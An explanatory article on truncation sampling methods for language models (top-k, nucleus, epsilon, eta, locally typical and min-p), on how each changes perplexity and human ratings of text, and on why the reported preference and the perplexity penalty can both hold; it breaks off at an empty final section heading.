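# Why truncation sampling improves language-model text while worsening perplexity

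## Next-word probabilities, truncation rules and perplexity

Truncation sampling is a family of methods for generating text with a language model, a program that gives a probability to every possible next word of a passage. At each step, the method sets the probability of the unlikely words to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next word according to them. The two best-known versions are top-k sampling and nucleus sampling, also called top-p. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used top-k sampling to produce short stories, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling. Both remain in use, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed conversational systems.

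Readers generally prefer text sampled from truncated probabilities to text sampled from the model's unaltered ones. But truncation worsens perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts human text, and often makes it infinite. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) noted that models with good perplexity but poor generated text had puzzled researchers for several years.

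### How a model assigns probabilities and produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

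Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the" at the start of a text, times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". This factorisation is exact for every distribution over texts.

Inside the model, a neural network turns the context into one number for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the token's logit $z_v$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

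$$P(v\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Because the softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, every token has some probability in every context, even where it would be absurd. The support of the distribution (the set of tokens with non-zero probability) is therefore the whole vocabulary. In most contexts, nearly all tokens are in the tail, the set of tokens to which the model gives low probability.

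Developers train the model on human text by adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the actual next token costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. How the model divided the rest of its probability among the other tokens does not enter the score. To see why this is a sensible target, let $P^*$ be the true distribution, the idealised distribution from which human text comes. The cross-entropy of the model against it has two parts:

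$$H(P^*,P_\theta)=H(P^*)+\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The first part is the entropy of human text, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P^*/P_\theta)$ over human text. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy would therefore match the true distribution. Real models fall short of this. Aboulalaâ notes that the true distribution generally lies outside the set that a given network can express, and that training may not find the best parameters.

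The trained model supplies a distribution over next tokens, and choosing a token from it is a separate step. Ancestral sampling, which some papers call pure sampling, draws each token from the unaltered distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length one, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The token drawn is the one whose piece the dart hits. Ancestral sampling is the only decoding rule that produces exact draws from the model's distribution over whole texts.

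Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and looks for a complete text with high probability. With GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search repeated itself, in one example writing the name of a Mexican university over and over. Ancestral sampling from the same prompt produced incoherent text.

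### Temperature and the truncation rules

To compare the rules, suppose the vocabulary has only seven tokens and that in some context the model gives them the probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01.

Temperature changes the shape of the distribution without removing anything from it. It divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u\exp(z_u/T)}\;\propto\;P(v)^{1/T}$$

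A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between token probabilities. At $T=0.5$, the probability of the leading token in the toy distribution rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and that of the last token falls from 0.01 to 0.0003. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences. At $T=2$, the same two tokens have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.045. No token's probability reaches zero at any positive temperature.

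Truncation does produce zeros. At each step a truncation rule picks a kept set $A$ of tokens and rescales their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{trunc}}(v)=\begin{cases}P(v)/Z & \text{if } v\in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad Z=\sum_{u\in A}P(u)$$

The quantity $Z$ is the retained mass, the total probability that the model gave to the kept set $A$ before rescaling. The rules differ only in how they pick $A$.

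**Top-k** sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Fan and colleagues used $k=10$ and found the results substantially better than those of beam search, which tended to produce short, generic sentences. They avoided fully random sampling because it can introduce very unlikely words, a kind of mistake absent from the model's training. On the toy distribution, $k=3$ keeps 0.87 of the probability mass and rescales the three remaining tokens to about 0.575, 0.287 and 0.138.

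The weakness of top-k is that it uses the same $k$ in every context. In an example from Aboulalaâ, one continuation has almost all the probability after "The capital of France is", so a $k$ of 40 includes dozens of implausible ones. After "The story begins with", the same $k$ may exclude many good continuations.

**Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, fixes the mass instead of the number. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens that reaches a threshold $p$:

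$$A=\text{the smallest set with}\;\sum_{v\in A}P(v)\ge p$$

With $p=0.9$ on the toy distribution, the three most likely tokens total only 0.87, so the rule adds a fourth and retains 0.93. It exceeds 0.9 because it can't keep part of a token. The number of tokens kept now depends on the shape of the distribution, and Holtzman and colleagues report that it tends to range from one to about a thousand.

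**Epsilon and eta sampling** come from Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, who objected that top-p can cut tokens with quite high probability. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, and top-p with $p=0.95$ therefore keeps that token alone, even if the runner-up has almost all of the remaining 0.04. Epsilon sampling sets a floor on each token's own probability:

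$$A=\{v: P(v)>\epsilon\}$$

Typical values are below 0.001, too small to cut anything from a seven-token vocabulary, but $\epsilon=0.03$ keeps five tokens of the toy distribution and 0.97 of the mass. A fixed floor fails when the distribution is very flat. If ten thousand words are equally likely, each has probability 0.0001, and a floor of 0.0009 excludes them all. Eta sampling lowers the floor in such cases, using the entropy $H$ of the model's distribution at that step:

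$$A=\{v: P(v)>\eta\},\qquad \eta=\min\!\left(\epsilon,\;\sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H}\right)$$

For the ten thousand equally likely words, $e^{-H}$ is 0.0001 and the threshold drops to 0.000003, so the rule keeps every word. On the toy distribution with $\epsilon=0.03$, the first term is smaller, so eta and epsilon sampling keep the same words.

**Locally typical sampling** starts from a different idea. Meister and colleagues proposed that people tend to choose words that are about as surprising as one would expect in the context. A token's surprise is $-\log P(v)$, and its expected value is the entropy $H$. The rule ranks tokens by the distance between the two,

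$$\left|H+\log P(v)\right|,$$

and keeps the closest ones until their mass reaches a threshold $\tau$. The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.37. The surprise of the second token is 1.39, almost exactly that, while the surprise of the first is only 0.69. With $\tau=0.9$ the rule keeps the same four tokens as top-p. With $\tau=0.2$, a value that Meister and colleagues tried for story generation, it keeps the second token only and discards the most probable one. Truncation does not always mean cutting the tail.

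**Min-p sampling**, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced, sets its floor as a fraction of the leading token's probability:

$$A=\{v: P(v)\ge p_{\text{base}}\cdot\max_u P(u)\}$$

"Turning Up the Heat" recommends setting the min-p floor at between 0.05 and 0.1 of the top token's probability. At 0.1, the floor for the toy distribution is 0.05, and four tokens survive. The rule is designed for high temperatures. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence describes a rainbow as the refraction and dispersion of something, and the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 reduced this to 34.4%. Top-p raised it only to 38.2%, because it also kept many weak candidates such as "water" and "moisture". Min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%.

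| Rule | Setting | Tokens kept, of seven | Retained mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | k = 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Top-p | p = 0.9 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Epsilon | ε = 0.03 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Eta | ε = 0.03 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Locally typical | τ = 0.9 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Locally typical | τ = 0.2 | 1 (the second) | 0.25 |
| Min-p | fraction 0.1 | 4 | 0.93 |

Implementations vary. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, for instance, keep the most probable token whenever a rule would otherwise keep none. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, gave the name "sampling adapter" to any function that takes the model's next-token distribution and returns another one, which includes temperature as well as truncation. They observed that researchers had found most adapters by trial and error and had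 only intuitive reasons for why they work.

### Held-out perplexity

Held-out perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy on human text that the model did not see in training:

$$\text{ppl}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 100, so perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. If the toy distribution is the true one and the model has learned it perfectly, the perplexity is $e^{1.37}$, or about 3.9, which is the lowest any model could achieve on such text. Models' perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text, divided into tokens the same way.

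Truncation gives every token outside the kept set a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single such token in the human text makes the perplexity of the entire sample infinite. Top-p with $p=0.9$ removes three tokens from the toy distribution that together make up 7% of human choices. If every position had this distribution, only about one 100-token passage in 1,400 would avoid all three. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) point out in *Sparse Text Generation* that researchers usually avoid the problem by generating text from the truncated distribution and reporting the perplexity of the untruncated one. The reported perplexity therefore does not measure the distribution that produced the text.

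One remedy is to give every token a small floor $\delta$ before taking logarithms. Martins and colleagues define a smoothed perplexity in this way, with $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary:

$$\text{ppl}_\delta=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P_{\text{trunc}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\delta}{1+\delta|V|}\right)$$

In their 2023 paper, Meister and colleagues used the same technique with a floor of 0.000001. With that floor in the top-p example above, and again taking the toy distribution as the true one, the four kept tokens account for 93% of human text and contribute 1.049 to the cross-entropy. The three cut tokens account for 7%, and each occurrence now has a loss of $-\log(0.000001)$, or 13.8, so they contribute 0.967. The total is 2.016, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 7.5, nearly double the 3.9 without truncation.

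Rescaling makes each kept token slightly more probable, which lowers cross-entropy by 0.067, but the cut tokens raise it by 0.714. The result also depends on the floor, which is arbitrary. With a floor of one in a billion, the perplexity would be about 12.2. Martins and colleagues concede that the smoothed score evaluates a modified version of the sparse distribution rather than the distribution itself. The score's absolute value means little, but it is useful for comparing rules at one fixed floor.

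### The perplexity of generated text

A second quantity goes by the same name. To compute the perplexity of generated text, researchers take text that a sampler has produced and measure how improbable a language model finds it. The scoring model may be the one that generated the text or a separate one. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set the two quantities side by side. With $R$ for the scoring model and $G$ for the distribution of the sampler's output, the cross-entropies behind them are:

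$$\text{held-out:}\quad H(P^*,R)=H(P^*)+\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,R)$$

$$\text{generated:}\quad H(G,R)=H(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)$$

Perplexity on held-out human text comes from a forward cross-entropy, which scores the model on human tokens. Perplexity on generated text comes from a reverse cross-entropy, which scores the sampler's tokens with a reference model standing in for the true distribution. Each cross-entropy is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. For held-out text the entropy is constant, so a lower score always means a closer fit. For generated text the entropy is that of the sampler's own output, so a sampler can lower the score just by becoming less varied. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that, at a fixed divergence from the reference model, reducing entropy by 0.1 per token lowers the perplexity of generated text by about a tenth. A sampler that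 always emits the reference model's most probable text gets the lowest score.

Truncation therefore lowers this second perplexity. Under the unaltered toy distribution, the samples have a perplexity of 3.9 with ancestral sampling, 3.3 with top-p ($p=0.9$), 3.0 with top-k ($k=3$), and 2.0 with greedy decoding. The same top-p rule raised held-out perplexity from 3.9 to 7.5 with the floor, and to infinity without it.

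Generated text can have low perplexity and still be bad. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with each of several methods and scored them with GPT-2 Large, the model that had produced them. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Greedy decoding scored 1.50, and about 74% of its passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of human passages. Top-k with $k=40$ scored 6.88, nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ scored 13.13, and ancestral sampling scored 22.73. Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good sampler should come close to the human figure rather than minimize perplexity, and by that standard nucleus sampling did best. If GPT-2 Large had matched the true distribution, its ancestral samples would have been about as probable, on average, as human text. They were much less probable, so the model and the true distribution must differ somewhere.

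Franca and Tong show how poorly the score can reflect text quality. One of their generators uses no trained model and cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web-text corpus in order of frequency, beginning with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Its output is gibberish and identical on every run, but it scored 19.6 with a standard scoring model. Real text from the corpus scored 17.1, and text from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 20.7.

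That trained model was a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually cannot compute exact held-out perplexity for such models, so they came to rely on the perplexity of generated text. A numerical error later showed that this measure can mislead. The programs often chose tokens by adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest sum. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic made these draws inaccurate, in effect lowering the temperature. They blamed this error for earlier reports that masked diffusion models, the leading variety, wrote better text than left-to-right models. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) identifies the error as effectively min-p truncation. When its researchers applied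 min-p deliberately and raised the cutoff, the perplexity of generated text fell to values they called suspiciously low.

The literature contains reports that truncation improves perplexity and reports that it ruins perplexity. Both can be correct, because the former concern generated text and the latter concern held-out human text. Much of the confusion about truncation comes from mixing up these two measurements.

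### The puzzle

The puzzle arises only with held-out perplexity, which truncation worsens even though readers prefer the resulting text. Developers train a language model by minimising cross-entropy, and held-out perplexity is the exponential of that same quantity on new text, so the unaltered distribution is already the best they could obtain by this score. Modern models also score well on it, which suggests that they estimate the true distribution accurately. If the estimates were perfect, every truncation rule would make the output less like human text, because it would forbid words that people sometimes write. The rules are also crude. They need only a few lines of code, ignore meaning, and apply the same cut whether the unlikely word is a mistake or an apt surprise.

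## What human readers and automatic detectors say about truncated text

The puzzle exists only if readers prefer truncated text. Most of the evidence comes from ratings of passages generated by GPT-2. Some experiments find a clear preference for truncated text over ancestral sampling, and others find almost none. The result depends largely on whether raters compare texts side by side and on how heavily the sampler truncates.

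### Quality at equal diversity

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) ran the largest of these comparisons. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 words of 48 documents and had it continue each one for exactly 30 tokens. They tested top-k, top-p, temperature and a method of their own, each at five settings. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test saw five continuations of one prompt at a time and gave each a label from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Raters often disagreed about the labels but agreed more about which of two texts was better, so Zhang and colleagues scored pairs. A continuation received +1 if its label was higher than the other's, −1 if it was lower and 0 if they were the same. The study collected more than 38,000 paired ratings of almost 10,000 continuations.

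Ancestral sampling had the lowest quality and the highest diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of a sampler's output, and they wrote the goal of text generation as a sum:

$$G(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[HJ(x)]+\lambda H(p)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution over whole texts that a sampler produces, $HJ(x)$ is the human judgement of text $x$, and $\lambda$ is how much variety matters for the task. A chatbot that answers every remark with "I don't know" may do well on the first term, since the reply is usually reasonable, but does very badly on the second.

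Stricter settings generally raised the ratings and lowered the entropy, so comparing two rules at arbitrary settings mostly shows which one was stricter. At equal entropy, top-k, top-p and temperature got similar ratings over a wide range. They differed only at low entropy, where top-p did best and temperature worst. Since temperature never sets a probability to zero, much of the improvement over ancestral sampling must come from moving probability away from unlikely tokens. The exact zeros, which make held-out perplexity infinite, seem to matter much less to readers.

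### The likelihood trap

Readers rate more probable text higher, but only up to a point. The repetitive output of beam search had already suggested that they would not like the most probable text best. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having crowdworkers rate 100 continuations across a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. Over 30 tokens, and taking natural logarithms, that turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

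Zhang and colleagues called the decline beyond this point the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was a sensible passage about the team's players, while a more likely one, at −14, soon began to repeat the prompt. A much less likely continuation, at −229, of a prompt about a telephone menu consisted of garbled names.

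Meister and colleagues use a biased coin in *Locally Typical Sampling* to illustrate why the most probable outcome can be a strange one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet that sequence would be very surprising because nearly all real sequences contain some tails. Similarly, human writing regularly includes words that were not the most likely choice, so a text without any such words is unlike human writing.

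The trap explains why a sampler should not truncate to the single most likely token, but not why ancestral sampling does badly, because ancestral samples rarely fall into it. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, texts above the turning point made up less than 0.5% of the model's probability, though the share varied greatly between prompts.

Zhang and colleagues designed their own method, selective sampling, to use the rising part of the curve. It draws a complete text from the model, rejects it if its log-probability is above the turning point, and otherwise accepts it with a chance that grows with its probability. This applies temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. Readers rated its texts below those of every other method at the same entropy. The researchers also paired samples from several decoders with ancestral samples of the same total probability. Readers clearly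 preferred the samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to their ancestral matches, but had no clear preference between the other decoders' samples and theirs.

These results suggest that readers respond to more than a text's total probability. A passage that is moderately predictable throughout can have the same total probability as one that combines very predictable words with a single absurd word. Rules that act on each token make the first kind of passage more likely, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was why selective sampling lost.

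### Combining ratings with probabilities

Ratings of single texts measure only the first term of the sum above. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) pointed out that human ratings capture quality but miss diversity, while held-out perplexity captures diversity but measures quality poorly. They proposed a score called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation).

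To compute HUSE, researchers take a set of human texts and a set of generated ones and describe each text by two numbers, the rating people give it and the probability the model assigns it. A simple classifier then labels each text as human or generated, based on the texts whose two numbers are most similar. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 0 if the classifier is never wrong and 1 if the two sets are indistinguishable and the classifier is wrong half the time. The score falls when the classifier can identify generated text by its low ratings or, if the text is well written but too predictable, by its probabilities.

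Holtzman and colleagues applied HUSE to the GPT-2 Large passages whose perplexities appeared earlier. For each passage, the model had continued the opening of a held-out web document (at most 40 tokens) for up to 200 tokens. For each method, 20 raters judged how typical each of 200 passages was, giving 4,000 ratings per method.

At first, top-k and nucleus sampling scored nearly zero on HUSE, although the raters favoured them. A single cut token gives a human text a probability of zero, which is also why its perplexity is infinite. Text from the truncated sampler never has zero probability, so the classifier can separate the two by probability alone. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the original distribution into the truncated one and generated the texts for HUSE from the mixture.

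| Method | Perplexity of generated text | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | – |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Self-BLEU measures how much each generated passage overlaps in wording with the others, so a higher value means less variety. Nucleus sampling was close to human text on all the measures and had the highest HUSE score. Top-k with $k=40$, a common setting, scored far below ancestral sampling because its passages were much more probable and more alike than human ones, which lowers HUSE even where readers do not mind. These results therefore support light truncation rather than truncation in general.

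The score of 0.97 is also for the mixture, not for nucleus sampling itself, so a small amount of the tail evidently does little harm. With $p=0.95$, the tail holds at most 5% of the probability at each step. If the mixing takes place token by token, the chance of sampling a tail token is at most 0.5% per step, or about one tail token in a 200-token passage, compared with up to ten under ancestral sampling.

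The passages show what raters were reacting to. When asked to continue a news item about stranded whales, the model under ancestral sampling wrote about a migration of "umidauda", an invented word apparently meaning a kind of bird. Truncation with nucleus sampling removed the nonsense word and kept the text fluent, but the model still seemed to confuse whales with birds.

### Narrower margins in other studies

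Hewitt and colleagues tested longer documents. Their raters saw the first 35 tokens of a document and the last 70 tokens of two candidates, each at least 900 tokens long, and chose the ending that more plausibly belonged to the same document. With 100 judgements per pairing, eta sampling beat top-p by 53 to 39. In a second study, which allowed ties and collected almost 300 judgements, eta sampling won by 53% to 40%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Raters may have preferred eta sampling because it keeps less likely but still plausible tokens that top-p cuts.

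Human endings beat top-p endings by 56 to 43 and eta-sampling endings by 53 to 42. Chance could explain either lead, since fair coin tosses would produce a gap at least as large more than a fifth of the time. The study also left out ancestral sampling, so it compares two truncation rules but doesn't test whether truncated text is better than untruncated text.

Truncation showed no clear advantage in a study that included ancestral sampling and had raters score texts one at a time. For *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on stories and had five raters score 200 stories per method from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and interest. Human stories averaged 4.12 and ancestral sampling 4.13. Nucleus and top-k sampling each averaged 4.09 or 4.13, depending on $p$ and $k$ respectively, and locally typical sampling averaged 4.13 or 4.15. With a standard error of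 0.02, these scores are practically the same.

Truncation may have made no difference here, perhaps because the extra training on stories had improved the model's estimates, or the scores may have been too coarse to show one. The example that Meister and colleagues print for ancestral sampling is visibly broken and contains the phrase "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle". A scale on which such a sampler ties with human authors probably misses differences that matter. Zhang and colleagues had already had this problem with absolute labels, so they switched to comparing pairs.

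Nguyen and colleagues tested newer models and reported that readers preferred min-p sampling to top-p in both quality and diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had omitted participants' scores for text sampled without truncation, which made up a third of the data.

The study used temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, with a stricter and a looser setting for each rule. Nguyen and colleagues pooled all the results into a single test, including those for a top-p setting of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and lowered top-p's average. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the looser settings, comparing min-p with top-p and with untruncated sampling at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after a correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in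 quality over untruncated sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant. At a temperature of 1, where untruncated sampling is ancestral sampling, Schaeffer and colleagues found no evidence that min-p was better in quality or diversity. In written comments, more participants said they preferred untruncated sampling than said they preferred min-p.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study, in which readers judged a complete story instead of three short paragraphs. It also applied temperature before truncation instead of after it. The order matters because a high temperature makes many poor tokens more likely, and truncation can remove them only if it comes afterwards. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p again scored highest only at high temperatures, where its own scores were lower than at milder settings. These studies suggest that truncation helps when a high temperature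 has damaged the distribution, but they provide little evidence that readers prefer truncated text at a temperature of 1.

### The information-rate hypothesis

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes a theory of why readers reject both very probable and very improbable text. It measures the information a text carries by its negative log-probability, and proposes that text seems human when it carries about as much information as human text does on average. Readers would then find very probable text dull because it carries too little information, and very improbable text hard to process because it carries too much.

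They tested this on stories from GPT-2 Medium and on news summaries from another model. For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 ancestral samples and checked whether texts that people rated highly had an information content close to it. The information content of highly rated texts clustered around the entropy, and texts within one standard deviation of it were rated higher on average than those outside. Badly rated texts tended to contain far too little information. This last result may largely reflect the poor text produced by searches for probable text, such as greedy decoding and beam search, several of which were included in the experiment.

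A reader preference for text with information near the model's entropy cannot explain why truncation would beat ancestral sampling. A model's entropy is, by definition, the average information in its ancestral samples. If readers wanted text near that level, ancestral sampling would already supply it, and truncation would move the text away from it. The results of Zhang and colleagues also fit this explanation poorly, because ratings kept rising with the text's probability up to a level that ancestral samples seldom reached.

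In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty and applied the hypothesis to single words instead of whole texts. Very predictable words in the second half of a sentence should not make up for a nearly impossible word in the first half, so their sampling rule applies to each word separately.

As evidence, they measured the difference between the information in each token of human text and the model's entropy at that position. The differences peaked around zero. This shows that the model's average uncertainty is about right, but it is weak evidence that speakers aim for a steady rate of information. A model whose probabilities were exactly right would show an average difference of zero no matter why people chose their words.

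Locally typical sampling has not done better than simpler rules. Its story ratings were too close to those of ancestral sampling to show a difference. Meister and colleagues reported that it reduced repetition, but Hewitt and colleagues found no such benefit in a harder test. They took the openings of Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 56% of continuations with locally typical sampling, 47% with top-p and 26% with eta sampling. Locally typical sampling also did slightly worse than the other truncation rules on MAUVE, an automatic score of how close a set of generated texts is to a set of human texts.

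### What readers miss and detectors find

Automatic detectors classify generated text very differently from people. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) compared text that GPT-2 Large generated with ancestral, top-k and nucleus sampling. They trained classifiers to separate generated passages from human ones and gave people the same task. Untrained crowdworkers did little better than guessing, so the human results used in the comparison come from university students who had first worked through ten examples together.

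Text from top-k sampling was the hardest for the students to recognise as machine-written and the easiest for the classifiers. Text from light nucleus sampling, with $p=0.96$, was no harder for the students to recognise than text from ancestral sampling. In general, as a sampler allowed more unlikely words, people became better at spotting its text and classifiers became worse. Ippolito and colleagues' explanation is that people notice contradictions and odd phrases, which often begin with an unlikely word, while classifiers detect statistical patterns that readers can't easily see, such as the overuse of common words.

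Truncation thus replaces an error that readers notice with one that they do not. In the toy distribution used earlier, top-p with $p=0.9$ cuts tokens that make up 7% of human choices, yet about one in nine human passages would contain none of those tokens over 30 positions. A reader who sees a single truncated passage of that length therefore has no reason to think anything is missing, and the absence becomes obvious only across many passages.

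A study that shows raters one text per method measures only quality, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero in the earlier sum. A program that returned the same excellent story to every reader would get the top rating. Showing raters several texts at once does not fully solve the problem. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that people rated varied sets of texts as less diverse when the texts were poor. To counter this, the study had raters score the quality of one text first, then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten texts, and ten texts are too few to reveal the loss of rare words.

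Readers may also want text that is less surprising than what people write. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) compared a strict and a loose setting of the same truncation rule, a variant of eta sampling. Raters preferred the strict setting, which has lower entropy, by 50% to 42%. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this preference to the study design, because raters who see one text per method cannot judge diversity. In the likelihood-trap experiment, ratings peaked at a perplexity of about 7, below the 12.38 that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text with the same model. This comparison is rough because the passages differed in length.

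Readers may prefer truncated text because it contains fewer mistakes, rather than because they like predictable text. People usually have a reason for writing an improbable word, whereas one drawn by a sampler is more likely to be a mistake. Readers could therefore enjoy surprise in human writing and still want less of it from a model. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, readers slightly preferred human endings to truncated ones. This fits the mistake explanation better, because readers who simply wanted predictability should have preferred the truncated endings.

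## Why perplexity hardly registers rare bad words

A model can make mistakes in a large share of the texts it generates and still have nearly perfect held-out perplexity, because perplexity depends only on the probabilities the model gives to words that people wrote. Giving a little probability to words that nobody would write therefore barely changes the model's loss, while giving zero probability to a word that someone later writes makes the loss infinite.

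### The cost of a little garbage

Suppose that a model has learned the true next-token distribution $P^*$ perfectly, except that at every step it gives a share $e$ of its probability to garbage, meaning tokens that make no sense in the context. With $G$ for the distribution of the garbage, the model's distribution is

$$Q(v)=(1-e)\,P^*(v)+e\,G(v)$$

Since $Q(v)$ is never less than $(1-e)P^*(v)$, the loss on any token satisfies

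$$-\log Q(v)\le-\log P^*(v)-\log(1-e)$$

The garbage therefore adds at most $-\log(1-e)$ nats per token to the cross-entropy (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms) and multiplies perplexity by at most $1/(1-e)$, no matter how absurd the garbage is.

With $e=0.001$, perplexity rises by about 0.1%, which would take GPT-2 Large's perplexity on human text from 12.38 to 12.39. But a sampler has the same small chance of drawing a garbage token at every step, so the chance that a text of $T$ tokens contains at least one is $1-(1-e)^T$. That is about 18% for 200 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Meister and colleagues give the 200-token case in their paper on sampling adapters and add that one such token can make the rest of the text incoherent.

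| Garbage share per token | Rise in perplexity | 200-token texts affected | 1,000-token texts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Perplexity penalizes the opposite error, leaving out valid tokens, far more heavily. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, contrast the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with total variation distance, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. An otherwise perfect model that can never produce a share $c$ of valid outputs has a total variation distance of only $c$ but an infinite KL divergence. Adding a garbage share of 0.001 and omitting a valid share of 0.001 are equally large errors in total variation, but in KL divergence the first is 0.001 and the second is infinite.

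### Why a model should hedge

A model that can't determine which tokens are impossible should therefore give every token some probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, illustrate the danger of assigning zero probability with a coin that rarely lands heads. If the training data contain no heads, the best-fitting estimate of the probability of heads is zero, and the KL divergence from the true coin is infinite. This problem arises constantly in language modeling because most contexts longer than a few tokens are new. Hewitt and colleagues write that a model must either work out which tokens have zero true probability, which is difficult, or hedge by giving every token some probability.

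Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 equally common contexts, and a word has a true probability of 10% in one of them but would be nonsense in the other 99. The model minimizes its expected loss by predicting the average probability, 0.1%, in all 100. An ancestral sampler would then write the word exactly as often as people do, but 99 out of 100 uses would be in contexts where it is nonsense.

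The softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, derive it as the best compromise between a high expected score and high entropy, which always leaves every token with some probability. Training can push the tail towards zero, but the push weakens as the tail's probabilities shrink. When a token does not occur, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit equals the token's probability. Once the tail's total probability has fallen to 0.001, the combined downward push on its tens of thousands of logits is also about 0.001.

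### Losses on whole texts

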